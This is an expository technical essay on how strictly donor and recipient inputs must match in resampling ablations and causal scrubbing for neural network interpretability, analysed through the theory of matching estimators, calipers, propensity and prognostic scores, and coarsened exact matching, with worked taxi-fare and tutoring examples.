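# Match tolerance in resampling ablations, examined with matching estimator theory

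## Resampling ablations and matching estimators

In a resampling ablation, an experimenter runs a trained neural network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the state that the same part has on a different input, and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. Researchers use these swaps to test explanations of how a network works. Suppose the explanation is that some part of the network represents only whether a number is greater than 3. Then swapping that part's state between two inputs whose numbers are both greater than 3 should not change the network's behaviour.

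Match tolerance is how alike two inputs must be for the experimenter to swap between them. It is easy to choose when the explanation concerns a yes-or-no property, but harder when it concerns a quantity, such as a length or a probability, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value.

Statisticians have worked on a very similar question since the 1940s. When they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, they often pair individuals with similar backgrounds, and they have to decide how close a match must be. These procedures are called matching estimators. Little published work connects them to resampling ablations.

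### Activations and ablation

Each component of a neural network takes in numbers from earlier components and passes on numbers of its own, called activations. In a language model, a component might be an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. Ablating a component means overwriting its activations to see what changes.

An ablation can replace a component's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its activation on another input from the dataset (resampling ablation). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into an average and a deviation specific to the input. In these terms, zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resampling ablation keeps the average but replaces the deviation with another input's.

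*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes the best-known argument for resampling. When a researcher says that a component doesn't matter, the sensible claim is that the network doesn't use the information the component's activations carry about this particular input, though it may still need activations of the usual size and spread. Substituting an activation from a random other input tests this claim, because the new value is one the component really produces but is unconnected to the right answer. The stronger claim that the network never uses the activations at all could be tested by replacing them with enormous numbers, but this would break almost any real network.

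Zero and mean ablation test how a slightly different network would behave. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives examples of how this misleads. The mean of a component's activations may not resemble any activation the component produces, so the rest of the network may receive a value unlike those it received in training. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and its predictions happen to be larger when it receives this unusual mean. Mean ablation then worsens performance on data where the predictions were already too high, which makes an irrelevant component look useful, and improves performance on data where they were too low.

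Another example is a network with three modules, trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The network normally relies on modules M1 and M2, and uses M3 when M2 is off. If the experimenter sets M2 to zero, M3 takes over and performance holds up, so M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling leaves M2 on but sending wrong information, so performance drops, which correctly shows that the network normally relies on M2.

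Redwood concedes that this last example is somewhat unrealistic, but real language models do contain components that take over for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied these components and also measured how much the replacement value matters. It ranked attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model, by the effect of ablating each one alone on a task about working out which person in a sentence receives something. That ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampled activations and 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread. The paper's own ranking method, which accounts for backup heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. The choice of replacement value can therefore change a result considerably, but how much depends on the rest of the procedure.

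Researchers still differ in how they ablate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments while acknowledging that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and reran them with mean ablation as a check. Its list of alternatives includes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation, and results also depend on the metric and the reference distribution, choices that researchers often leave implicit. Match tolerance is another such choice, since it determines which inputs may supply the replacement.

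### Causal scrubbing on a small example

Plain ablation is useful for testing claims about which components matter, but less useful for testing claims about what information each one processes. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood's PDF version of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for building a more general method, causal scrubbing. It takes a full hypothesis about a network, works out every activation swap that would be harmless if the hypothesis were true, and makes those swaps at random, many at a time.

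The researcher first has to state the hypothesis precisely, as a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the simple algorithm that supposedly explains it, and a correspondence that assigns a component of the network to each step of the algorithm. The correspondence does not specify how to translate a step's value into an activation.

In Redwood's example, each input is three numbers with a true-or-false label. The network has components A, B and C, which all feed into D, and the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) compares D's output with the label. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second number is greater than 3, and D represents whether at least one of them is; the third number and component C are irrelevant. A component's *hypothesis feature* is the property of the input that it represents under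 the hypothesis.

The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". The first is the *recipient*, the input whose run the experimenter alters, and the second is the *donor*, which supplies the replacement activation. The donor may supply A's activation because both inputs begin with a number greater than 3. It may also supply D's, because each input has at least one number greater than 3 in the first two places, but not B's, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

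A, B and C all read the same input, but the swaps need to treat them separately. Redwood therefore redraws the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing A's activation with the donor's is then the same as replacing the copies of the input upstream of A with the donor's input, which leaves the other branches unchanged.

The tree also allows a much freer kind of swap. If A represents something about the first number only, then the second and third numbers that reach A can come from any input. The same goes for the first and third numbers that reach B, and for everything that reaches C. These values don't need to match because, under the hypothesis, none of this information matters.

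The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the inputs. Here is one pass, with the draws after the first made up for illustration:

1. Draw a recipient at random, say (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The label stays fixed throughout.
2. The output depends on D, so draw a donor that agrees with the recipient on D's feature. The input (1, 9, 2) will do, since 9 is greater than 3.
3. D depends on A and B, so draw a donor for each. These must agree with (1, 9, 2), which has taken over as the reference. A's donor needs a first number of 3 or less, say (2, 7, 8). B's donor needs a second number above 3, say (0, 4, 1). C can have any input, say (6, 2, 5).
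4. Fill in the irrelevant numbers at random. A keeps the 2 from its donor, takes the other two numbers from a random input, and ends up running on (2, 3, 6). B keeps its 4 and runs on (7, 4, 5).
5. Compute D from these three activations, compare the result with the label, and record the loss. Repeat with fresh draws and average.

If the hypothesis is right, A registers a small number, B registers a large one, and D is still "true". The answer at A has flipped, since the original recipient began with a 5, but the hypothesis allows this because D carries forward only whether at least one number was large. A network that used both comparisons, or the exact size of the first number, would be more likely to give a wrong output after the resampling.

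In step 4, all the irrelevant inputs to a given component come from the same random draw. Otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher had represented a layer of the network as one box or as twelve.

The rule for choosing donors occupies a single line of Redwood's pseudocode. A candidate `x` is eligible if it passes the test

`n_I.value_on(ref_x) == n_I.value_on(x)`

where `n_I` is a step of the simple algorithm and `ref_x` is the current reference input. The program then picks uniformly at random from the eligible inputs. The double equals sign means strict equality: the donor must have exactly the recipient's value, and a near miss counts for no more than a wild one. This strictness has a mathematical benefit as well, because it keeps the distribution of inputs at every component the same as in the dataset. It also has a small quirk. The recipient always agrees with itself,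 so it remains in its own pool of donors, and a draw can be a *self-match*, which changes nothing.

Passing the test is good evidence for a hypothesis but not proof. The swaps check only whether the network groups inputs as the hypothesis does. A component that represented "3 or less" where the hypothesis had "greater than 3" would sort the inputs into the same two groups and also pass. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

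### Percentage of loss recovered

Scrubbing yields an average loss, which needs a scale. Redwood compares it with the loss of the untouched network and with the loss after shuffling the labels, so that each output meets the label of some random other input:

**percentage of loss recovered = 100% × (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)**

The score is 100% if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it as much as shuffling the labels does. With an original loss of 0.2, a shuffled loss of 4.2 and a scrubbed loss of 1.2, the score is (4.2 − 1.2) ÷ (4.2 − 0.2), or 75%.

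The shuffled baseline is deliberate. It keeps the network's guesses exactly as confident as they were and breaks only their connection to the truth, which suits an experiment about why the network makes its guesses. But it is a lenient baseline, because confident wrong answers produce a high loss. According to the appendix, the shuffled loss is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess with no information.

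On a yes-or-no task with evenly split labels, a network that always gives 99% to the right answer has a loss of about 0.01 in the usual logarithmic units. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to about 2.31. A rule that ignores the input and always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69, which recovers 70% of the difference between those two losses (own calculations). So a score of 70% does not mean that a researcher has explained 70% of what the network does. Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and note that it can go above 100% or below zero. It works best for comparing one hypothesis with another on the same network and data.

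Comparisons across papers are riskier because the baseline varies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a loss-recovery formula of the same form, but its 0% point is the loss after replacing activations with zeros, averages or noise. The same scrubbed network could get quite different percentages under the two definitions.

### Interchange interventions

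That survey names two popular ways of checking an explanation causally, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions. An interchange intervention involves the same swap, but the prediction is different. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call the recipient the base input and the donor the source input.

Their worked example is a task about pairs of shapes. The input is two pairs, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. In the base input, triangle–triangle and triangle–square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input, square–triangle and triangle–triangle, only the second pair matches, so the answer is also "false". If a certain group of neurons represents whether the first pair matches, then running the base with those neurons set to their activations on the source should change the output to "true",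 because the rest of the network will compute as if neither pair matched. Neither input produces that answer by itself, so this is a fairly demanding test. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the simple algorithm, given the same intervention, produce the same output.

Causal scrubbing uses a donor that agrees with the recipient on the feature and predicts that nothing changes. An interchange intervention also allows donors that disagree, and uses the simple algorithm to predict the new output. Geiger and colleagues observe that causal scrubbing uses this algorithm only to select donors and never intervenes on it. Their restatement of the scrubbing procedure contains the same strict equality as Redwood's pseudocode.

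Tolerance matters more for scrubbing because the experimenter predicts "no change", so any mismatch in the feature can raise the loss even if the explanation is true. The donor does not need to match when the experimenter can compute the correct output for any donor.

### Matching in observational studies

A randomised experiment assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups differ only randomly. In an observational study, the reasons people end up treated often affect the outcome too. Matching is meant to correct for this. Stuart's (2010) review, *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines matching broadly as any method that aims to give the treated and control groups similar distributions of *covariates*, the background characteristics measured before treatment.

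In a made-up example, a school offers tutoring, and eight pupils later take an exam. Three had the tutoring (the treated units) and five did not (the controls). The covariates are an earlier test score and the number of days absent.

| Pupil | Tutored? | Earlier score | Days absent | Log-odds of tutoring | Propensity score | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | yes | 50 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 61 |
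| T2 | yes | 58 | 4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 66 |
| T3 | yes | 38 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 50 |
| C1 | no | 48 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 57 |
| C2 | no | 59 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 63 |
| C3 | no | 70 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.20 | 72 |
| C4 | no | 75 | 5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 77 |
| C5 | no | 80 | 2 | −2.6 | 0.07 | 81 |

The tutored pupils average 59 in the exam and the others average 70. The tutored pupils also had lower earlier scores, which suggests that the school gave tutoring to pupils who were already struggling. The 11-point gap is therefore a misleading estimate of tutoring's effect.

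No tutored pupil has exactly the same covariates as an untutored one, so exact matching would leave nothing to compare. One alternative is to reduce the covariates to a single number, the *propensity score*, which is the probability that a unit receives the treatment given its covariates. Researchers normally have to estimate it, often by logistic regression, but in this example the log-odds of tutoring are known to be 0.1 × (60 − earlier score) + 0.2 × (days absent − 5). Converting these log-odds to a probability gives the propensity score. The score is useful because treated and control units with the same score have the same distribution of the covariates that went into it. Two pupils with equal scores may still differ, one with a worse test result and the other with more absences, but across many such pairs the differences even out.

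The next decision is how close a control must be to a treated unit to count as a match. A *caliper* sets the maximum distance. A conventional caliper is 0.2 standard deviations, which here is 0.36 on the log-odds scale. With that caliper, T1 matches C1 at a distance of 0.2, and T2 matches C2 at a distance of 0.1. T3 has no match because the nearest control is 1.8 away.

T3 falls outside the *common support*, the range of propensity scores in which both groups have members. The treated pupils' scores run from 0.50 to 0.95 and the controls' from 0.07 to 0.77, so the groups overlap between 0.50 and 0.77. The data therefore don't show how a pupil like T3 does without tutoring. With a wider caliper, T3 would have a match, but a poor one. Dropping T3 avoids the bad comparison but changes the question, because the estimate then describes only pupils like T1 and T2.

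In the two matched pairs, the tutored pupils did better by 4 and 3 points, so the estimated effect is a gain of 3.5 points, where the raw comparison showed a loss of 11. Before trusting this estimate, a researcher checks *balance*, the agreement between the two groups' covariate distributions. Matching changed the average earlier scores from 48.7 for the tutored pupils and 66.4 for the others to 54.0 and 53.5. Average absences changed from 6 and 4 to 4.5 and 5. Because balance is a property of the groups, it can be good even though neither pair matches exactly. T1's earlier score is 2 points above C1's and T2's is 1 point below C2's, so the errors partly cancel.

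These methods adjust only for what was measured. If the tutored pupils were also more motivated, and motivation is not among the covariates or closely related to them, some of the 3.5 points could be due to motivation. Stuart describes as key the assumption that no such hidden differences remain, which cannot be tested directly with the data.

### Where exact agreement runs out

The vocabulary of matching estimators carries over fairly easily to swap experiments. The recipient corresponds to the treated unit, the donor to the matched control, the hypothesis feature to the covariate, and the loss to the outcome. Causal scrubbing, as Redwood described it, is exact matching with a random choice among the matches.

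Exact matching works well for a feature like "greater than 3". In a dataset of 1,000 inputs that split evenly on the feature, every recipient has about 500 donors besides itself. The number of donors falls quickly when a component represents several things jointly (own calculation). If ten independent yes-or-no features must all agree, there are 1,024 combinations, and a recipient has on average about one donor besides itself. With twenty features, roughly one recipient in a thousand has any. The same happens with real covariates. Stuart cites a 1947 study that started with 671 treated people and 523 controls and found only 23 pairs that agreed exactly on six categorical covariates.

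Exact matching works even worse for a continuous feature, because two inputs may never share exactly the same value. The pseudocode still runs without error, but the only eligible donor is the recipient itself, so it replaces the activation with an identical copy. If this happens for every recipient, the swaps at that component change nothing, and the hypothesis about it passes whether or not it is true, even though exact matching seems like the strictest possible rule.

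Redwood offers a way around this for some quantities. If the researcher has a formula that predicts the component's activation from the input, they can split the activation into the predicted part and a remainder, and resample only the remainder. But this requires knowing how the network encodes the quantity, which is a much stronger hypothesis than the claim that the component represents it.

Otherwise the experimenter has to accept donors that are close but not equal, and must choose a *tolerance*, the largest difference in the hypothesis feature at which two inputs still count as equivalent. If the tolerance is very small, most recipients can draw only themselves. A very large tolerance lets the swaps destroy information that the network uses even when the hypothesis is correct, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The experimenter therefore needs to know how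 much of a low score comes from a wrong explanation and how much from inexact matches.

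## What a swap experiment estimates when matches are inexact

### The average loss within a tolerance

Take a single component. Let x be a recipient, x′ a donor, and h(x) the value of the hypothesis feature on x. Write ℓ(x, x′) for the loss when the network runs on x but the component has its activation from x′. With a tolerance of c, the quantity that the experiment estimates (its *estimand*, in statistics) is

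**L(c) = the average over recipients x of [the average of ℓ(x, x′) over donors x′ with |h(x′) − h(x)| ≤ c]**

Every recipient has the same weight, however many donors it has. Using L(c) as the scrubbed loss in the earlier formula gives the percentage of loss recovered.

Suppose a network predicts taxi fares from descriptions of trips. A trip costs 1 per kilometre, plus 2 at night. Trips are 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 or 11 km long, and the dataset has many of each length, half by day and half by night. The network predicts every fare perfectly, and one component carries the whole fare. A researcher proposes that this component represents distance, which is nearly right but leaves out the night charge.

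With a tolerance of 3 km, a 4 km trip can receive its activation from a trip of 1, 2, 4, 5 or 7 km, at either time of day. If the loss is the squared error of the prediction, it averages 6.0 after the swaps. The original loss is 0 and the shuffled loss is 25, so the score is 76%. (All figures for the taxi example are own calculations.)

Unless matching is exact, mismatches can accumulate in a full causal scrub, because it repeats the matching at every step, each time against the latest reference input. If three components in a row all represent distance, the input that finally reaches the network can be 9 km away from the original recipient even though each match is within 3 km.

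Set out in full, the correspondence with a matching study is:

| Matching study | Tutoring example | Swap experiment | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated unit | Tutored pupil | Recipient | The trip whose fare the network predicts |
| Pool of controls | Untutored pupils | Donor pool | Trips within 3 km of its length |
| Matching covariate | Earlier score, absences | Hypothesis feature | Distance |
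| Control's outcome, in place of the treated unit's missing one | Untutored pupil's exam mark | Donor's activation, in place of the recipient's own | The other trip's activation |
| Average effect on the treated | Average gain among tutored pupils | Average rise in loss over recipients | 6.0 − 0 |

### Tolerance error and hypothesis error

The taxi score falls 24 points short of 100%. To see why, suppose the experimenter accepted only donors of exactly the recipient's length, other than the recipient itself. Half of them would still differ in the night charge, which gives a squared error of 4 half the time, or 2 on average. The score would be 92%. Calling this exact-donor loss L(exact), the rise in loss splits into two parts:

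**L(c) − L(original) = [L(c) − L(exact)] + [L(exact) − L(original)]**

The first bracket is the *tolerance error*, which comes from donors that differ from recipients in the hypothesis feature. The second is the *hypothesis error*, which remains when donors agree on the feature exactly. Dividing each by the difference between the shuffled and original losses converts it to percentage points. In the taxi example, the tolerance error is 16 points and the hypothesis error is 8. A researcher who saw only the 76% might attribute the whole shortfall to a poor hypothesis, although two-thirds of it comes from inexact matching.

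Tolerance error resembles the bias that inexact matching causes in an observational study. Aikens, Greaves and Baiocchi (2019) give a formula for that bias in *A Pilot Design for Observational Studies*, assuming that treatment adds the same amount to every unit's outcome and that the untreated outcome is a function of the covariates plus noise. The bias is then the average, over matched pairs, of the treated unit's expected untreated outcome minus its control's. The formula holds however the researcher chose the pairs.

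In the tutoring example, inexact matching accounts for roughly 0.4 of the estimated gain of 3.5 points (own calculation, ignoring absences). A straight line fitted to the five untutored pupils rises by about 0.76 exam points for each point of earlier score. T1 scored 2 points higher than its match on the earlier test, which corresponds to about 1.5 exam points, and T2 scored 1 point lower, which corresponds to about −0.8. The average of the two is about 0.4.

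Those two mismatches partly cancelled because the formula averages signed differences. Mismatches in a swap experiment usually don't cancel this way, because the network makes a separate prediction after each swap and each prediction has its own loss. A donor trip that is 2 km too long and one that is 2 km too short each produce a squared error of 4. Aikens and colleagues' bound on the mean squared error of the matching estimate is a closer parallel, because it contains the average *squared* difference within pairs.

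Hypothesis error and the bias from unmeasured covariates, such as the pupils' motivation, both come from something left out of the matching. An unmeasured covariate biases a matching study only if it differs between the matched groups, whereas hypothesis error depends on whether each donor has the same value as its own recipient. In the taxi example, exactly half of the recipients and half of the donors are night trips, so the groups are balanced on the night charge, but leaving it out of the matching still causes a loss of 8 points.

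In an observational study, hidden bias is a nuisance, and the best available check is often a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strongly a hidden factor would have to affect people's odds of treatment to change the study's conclusion. In a swap experiment, the corresponding error, the hypothesis error, is what the researcher wants to know, and they can measure it directly by using exact donors. If the researcher suspects that the night charge causes the error, they can add it to the hypothesis feature and see whether the 8 points disappear.

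The two errors always add up to the total, but the split doesn't always separate their causes cleanly. Suppose that all trips of 7 km or more happen at night and all shorter trips by day. Exact donors then always have the right night charge, so the hypothesis error is zero even though the hypothesis omits the charge. With a tolerance of 3 km, some donors come from the other side of the 7 km boundary and have the wrong charge. The score is 83%, and about 6 of the 17 missing points come from the night charge, although the split counts all 17 as tolerance error. Redwood Research acknowledges a version of this limitation when it says that causal scrubbing can't show which of two features a component represents if they always occur together in the dataset.

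Hypothesis error can also be too low because it is an average. According to *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a false hypothesis can recover the full loss if the swaps help the network on some inputs and hurt it on others. The error can even be negative. In an example from Redwood Research, a network is asked for a bit that it can't work out. On "easy" inputs, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. On "hard" inputs, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know".

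Now take the false hypothesis that the network gives the correct answer on hard inputs. Half of the donors for a hard input are then easy inputs on which the network happened to guess that answer. After the swaps, the network gets half of the hard inputs right and none wrong. Its average reward rises from 0.25 to about 2.6 (own calculation), so the false hypothesis scores higher than a perfect one would.

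### Where the comparison with matching fails

Stuart explains that a researcher can observe how a person fares with a treatment or without it, but never both, so estimating a causal effect is a missing-data problem. Matching fills in the missing outcome with one from a similar person. For example, an untutored pupil's exam mark stands in for the mark a tutored pupil would have got without tutoring.

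A swap experiment has no missing outcomes, because the experimenter runs the network on the recipient with its own activation, runs it again with the donor's, and records both losses. Lorenz and Tull (2026) make a related point about interpretability in general in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, which is that the researcher knows the detailed system perfectly, unlike someone modelling the weather or a brain. A dataset of 1,000 inputs has a million recipient–donor pairs, including self-matches. With a small network, the experimenter could run them all and compute L(c) for that dataset with no sampling error, but would still have to ask whether the inputs represent the wider population.

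A swap experiment also doesn't require a model of treatment selection, such as a propensity score, because every input can be a recipient and the experimenter's own rule assigns the donors. If a recipient has 40 eligible donors, each has a 1 in 40 probability of being chosen, and every other input has a probability of zero. In a tutoring study, by contrast, schools choose which pupils to tutor, and the researcher has to reconstruct that choice from the covariates.

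The tolerance also plays a different role. In the tutoring study, a wider caliper changes who is compared with whom, and perhaps which pupils stay in the study, but it doesn't change the tutoring, which has already happened. In the taxi example, a wider tolerance changes the intervention on the network. With a tolerance of 1 km, a 4 km trip receives activations from trips of 4 or 5 km. With a tolerance of 3 km, it receives them from trips of anywhere between 1 and 7 km. Each intervention has its own correct value of L(c).

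So L(c) is a biased measurement only if the researcher wanted L(exact). This is the case when the hypothesis is that the component represents distance, and the researcher uses near matches because exact ones are scarce. But the hypothesis could instead be that differences of up to 3 km don't matter to the network. Swaps at 3 km then test the hypothesis itself, and the whole 24-point shortfall counts against it. Redwood Research suggests thinking of a hypothesis as a rule for which swaps to permit, which makes the tolerance part of the hypothesis. Before splitting the shortfall, a researcher therefore needs to decide whether the tolerance is a claim about the network or only a way to get enough matches from the dataset.

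### Propensity scores and prognostic scores

Matching studies often combine covariates into a single score. One such score, the propensity score, summarises how the covariates relate to treatment.

Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, described an alternative that summarises how the covariates relate to the outcome. In symbols, with X for the covariates, T for treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without treatment:

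- A propensity score e(X) is the probability that T = 1 given X. Once e(X) is known, T is independent of X.
- A *prognostic score* Ψ(X) is any function of X such that, once Ψ(X) is known, Y(0) is independent of X.

*Assignment-Control Plots* (2021) points out that researchers often use the term more loosely, for the outcome they would expect without treatment. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) summarises the contrast as sufficiency for the treatment versus sufficiency for the outcomes.

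Two of the untutored pupils, C3 and C4, have nearly equal propensity scores but clearly different prognostic scores. C4 had a better earlier score than C3, which made tutoring less likely, but more absences, which made it more likely, so their log-odds of tutoring are almost the same. With a caliper of 0.36, they would count as interchangeable. Yet the line fitted to the untutored pupils predicts exam marks of about 73 for C3 and 77 for C4 (own calculation), and their actual marks were 72 and 77.

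The hypothesis feature in a swap experiment is much closer to a prognostic score than to a propensity score. If a component represents only distance, then the donor's distance alone should be enough to predict how the donor's activation will affect the recipient's loss. This condition concerns the outcome, not how anyone chose the donor.

Prognostic scores are hard to check in an observational study because nobody sees how the treated people would have done without treatment. Hansen notes that prognostic scoring has limitations on its own and presents it mainly as a complement to propensity scoring. A swap experiment avoids this difficulty because the experimenter can insert the donor's activation and observe the result. But a swap experiment tests whether a particular component carries the information, which a prognostic score doesn't involve. For example, distance would predict a taxi fare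 well even if the network computed distance in another component.

The comparison also suggests how to measure closeness. Aikens and colleagues ran simulations with ten covariates, only two of which affected treatment or outcome. They compared matching on a propensity score, on propensity and prognostic scores together, and on all ten covariates using Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the covariates' spread and correlation. When treatment and outcome depended on the same covariate, the ten-covariate method was by far the most biased, because it gave the irrelevant covariates as much weight as the relevant ones. Matching on a hypothesis feature with many parts could have the same problem, since two inputs might be close overall but differ in the one part that the network responds to.

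A prognostic model used to tune the measure of closeness to the outcome can overfit the controls it was built on and bias the comparison that follows. Aikens and colleagues therefore build the model on a separate set of controls, which they exclude from the final analysis. An experimenter who uses the network's losses to decide which differences in the feature matter should likewise compute the score on inputs not used for that decision.

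### Error in the outputs

Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, already has a notion of an approximately correct explanation. This notion applies to the results of an intervention and is easy to confuse with match tolerance, which limits the inputs the experimenter may swap.

In exact causal abstraction, intervening on the network and translating the result into the simple algorithm's terms must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues relax this requirement by measuring how far apart the two answers are. The researcher chooses a measure of the difference, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the differences, such as an average.

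Their example is a detailed model that adds whole numbers and a simpler one that adds only multiples of ten. For 17 and 25, the detailed model gets 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simpler model rounds first and gets 10 + 20 = 30. The answers differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. The rounding rule determines which inputs count as the same, much as a tolerance does. The average error measures how well the simpler model performs under that rule, and a researcher could accept or reject this level of error without changing the rule.

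Other versions summarise the error differently. Geiger and colleagues mention one that takes the largest difference instead of the average. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, compare whole distributions of results and look for the worst case as background conditions vary within a set distance of those in the data. That distance is an allowance for changes in background conditions, and it also doesn't specify how similar a donor and a recipient must be.

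Causal scrubbing, as originally described, requires exact matches, but Redwood Research accepted hypotheses that lost some performance. It tested three explanations of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. They recovered 88%, 84% and 72% of performance, and Redwood judged them reasonably but not completely accurate. Because the matches were exact, the whole shortfall is hypothesis error. Redwood calls the combination of strict matching and lenient scoring an inconsistency. It experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis gives some swaps a higher probability than others, which would allow near matches. However, it reported unresolved conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

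The match tolerance and the pass mark have to be set together. Suppose the taxi company drops its night charge, so that the fare depends only on distance and the researcher's hypothesis is exactly right. With a tolerance of 3 km, the score would still be only 83%. A researcher who required 90% would reject this true hypothesis, but lowering the pass mark to allow for the tolerance might lead them to accept a false one.

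### Unlimited and zero tolerance

If the tolerance is wide enough to include every input, the hypothesis feature no longer restricts which inputs can be swapped. The experiment becomes an ordinary resampling ablation, which tests the claim that the component is unimportant. Redwood Research treats unimportant components the same way, by giving them a feature that has the same value on every input. In the taxi example, a tolerance of 10 km or more reduces the score to 0%, because the component carries all the information the network needs.

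The score with unlimited tolerance is a baseline for the others. Suppose a different component scores 95% with unlimited tolerance and 97% when donors must be within 3 km. The 97% is weak evidence that this component represents distance, because random donors give almost the same score. In the taxi example, matching within 3 km raises the score from 0% to 76%, which is much better evidence that distance matters, even though 76% is lower than 97%.

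At the other extreme, a tolerance of zero should leave only the hypothesis error. It does so in the taxi example because many trips have exactly the same length. If the dataset recorded distances to the nearest centimetre, each trip might match only itself. The score would then rise from 92% to 100%, and the experiment would not detect the night charge.

Discrete features with many parts can have the same problem. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular surname at three others. A large web dataset probably contains only one such text, so no other input could serve as its donor. Redwood notes that the problem goes away if the experimenter can produce matching inputs without searching the dataset. For example, an experimenter who could write a second trip description with the same distance and a different time of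 day could measure the hypothesis error directly.

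## Choosing the form of equivalence: classes, bins, calipers or nearest neighbours

An experimenter who can't require exact agreement has to choose the form of the tolerance before its width. The form is the rule that decides which inputs may act as donors. Matching studies mostly use classes, bins, calipers or nearest neighbours. Suppose a dataset contains six taxi trips, of 1.0, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 5.9 and 9.6 km. The table shows which donors each rule allows for two of them.

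| Form | Who may be a donor | For the 3.1 km trip | For the 9.6 km trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Trips of exactly the same length | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| Bin | Trips in the same interval (0–3, 3–6, 6–9 or 9–12 km) | 3.1, 3.5, 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Caliper | Trips within 1 km | 2.8, 3.1, 3.5 | 9.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | The two closest other trips | 2.8, 3.5 | 3.5, 5.9 |

With exact classes, the 3.1 km and 9.6 km trips can each match only themselves. The bins allow the 5.9 km trip as a donor for the 3.1 km trip but exclude the 2.8 km trip, which is only 0.3 km shorter. The caliper provides sensible donors for the 3.1 km trip but leaves the 9.6 km trip with none. The nearest-neighbour rule always provides donors, but those for the 9.6 km trip are 3.7 and 6.1 km shorter than it.

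Matching by class or bin is *transitive*, which means that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Caliper matching isn't transitive, and nearest-neighbour matching isn't even symmetric. For example, the 5.9 km trip is a donor for the 9.6 km trip, but not the other way round, because the 5.9 km trip has two closer neighbours. These properties affect whether a useful guarantee of causal scrubbing still holds.

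### Classes keep the distribution of inputs

Causal scrubbing draws a donor at every step of the simple algorithm, and each donor becomes the reference for the next draw. If the draws favoured some inputs over others, the experiment would test the network on a different mix of inputs than the dataset contains. Redwood Research proves in Lemma 1 that this doesn't happen with exact classes. The feature values that reach each step during scrubbing have the same joint distribution as they would if the algorithm ran on random inputs from the dataset.

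The proof works backwards from the output, where the reference is a random draw from the dataset and so has the right distribution. If the reference at some later point in the procedure also has the right distribution, and the next donor is drawn at random from the reference's class, then the donor has the right distribution too. For example, if a class contains 300 of the dataset's 1,000 inputs, the reference falls in that class with probability 0.3, and each member then has a 1 in 300 chance of being the donor, so its overall chance is 1 in 1,000. The size of the class cancels, so every input in the dataset is equally likely to be the donor, and the same argument applies to the next draw.

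The lemma covers combinations of values as well as single values. When a step reads two features, their values come from two different donors, but both donors agree exactly with the same reference, so the reference has the same pair of values. If long trips in a dataset usually happen at night, the pairs "long, night" and "long, day" appear as often during scrubbing as in the dataset.

Redwood Research also proves that, of all the ways to choose inputs that satisfy Lemma 1, scrubbing has the highest entropy, meaning it is as random as the constraint allows. So it keeps the relationships that are important under the hypothesis and randomises everything else. Both proofs require classes that don't overlap.

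### Bins and coarsened exact matching

Binning a continuous feature creates such classes. If the hypothesis feature is the bin label instead of the exact value, Lemma 1 applies unchanged.

Statisticians call this approach *coarsened exact matching*, and *Causal Inference without Balance Checking* (Iacus, King and Porro, 2012) describes the procedure. The researcher groups each covariate's values into ranges, so that units in the same range on every covariate form a cell. The researcher then matches treated and control units within each cell, drops those without a counterpart, and analyses the rest using their original values. If a cell contains unequal numbers of treated and control units, the researcher weights the controls so that they count in proportion to the treated units there. A swap experiment needs no such weights, because each recipient draws its donor from its own cell.

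Bins are attractive mainly because the researcher knows the largest possible mismatch in advance. With bins 3 km wide, no donor can be more than 3 km from its recipient. The researcher can also change the bins for one covariate without loosening the limit on another. Iacus and colleagues contrast this with methods that fix the number of matches, where the researcher finds out how good the matches are only afterwards. They acknowledge that calipers have the same advantage if each covariate has its own.

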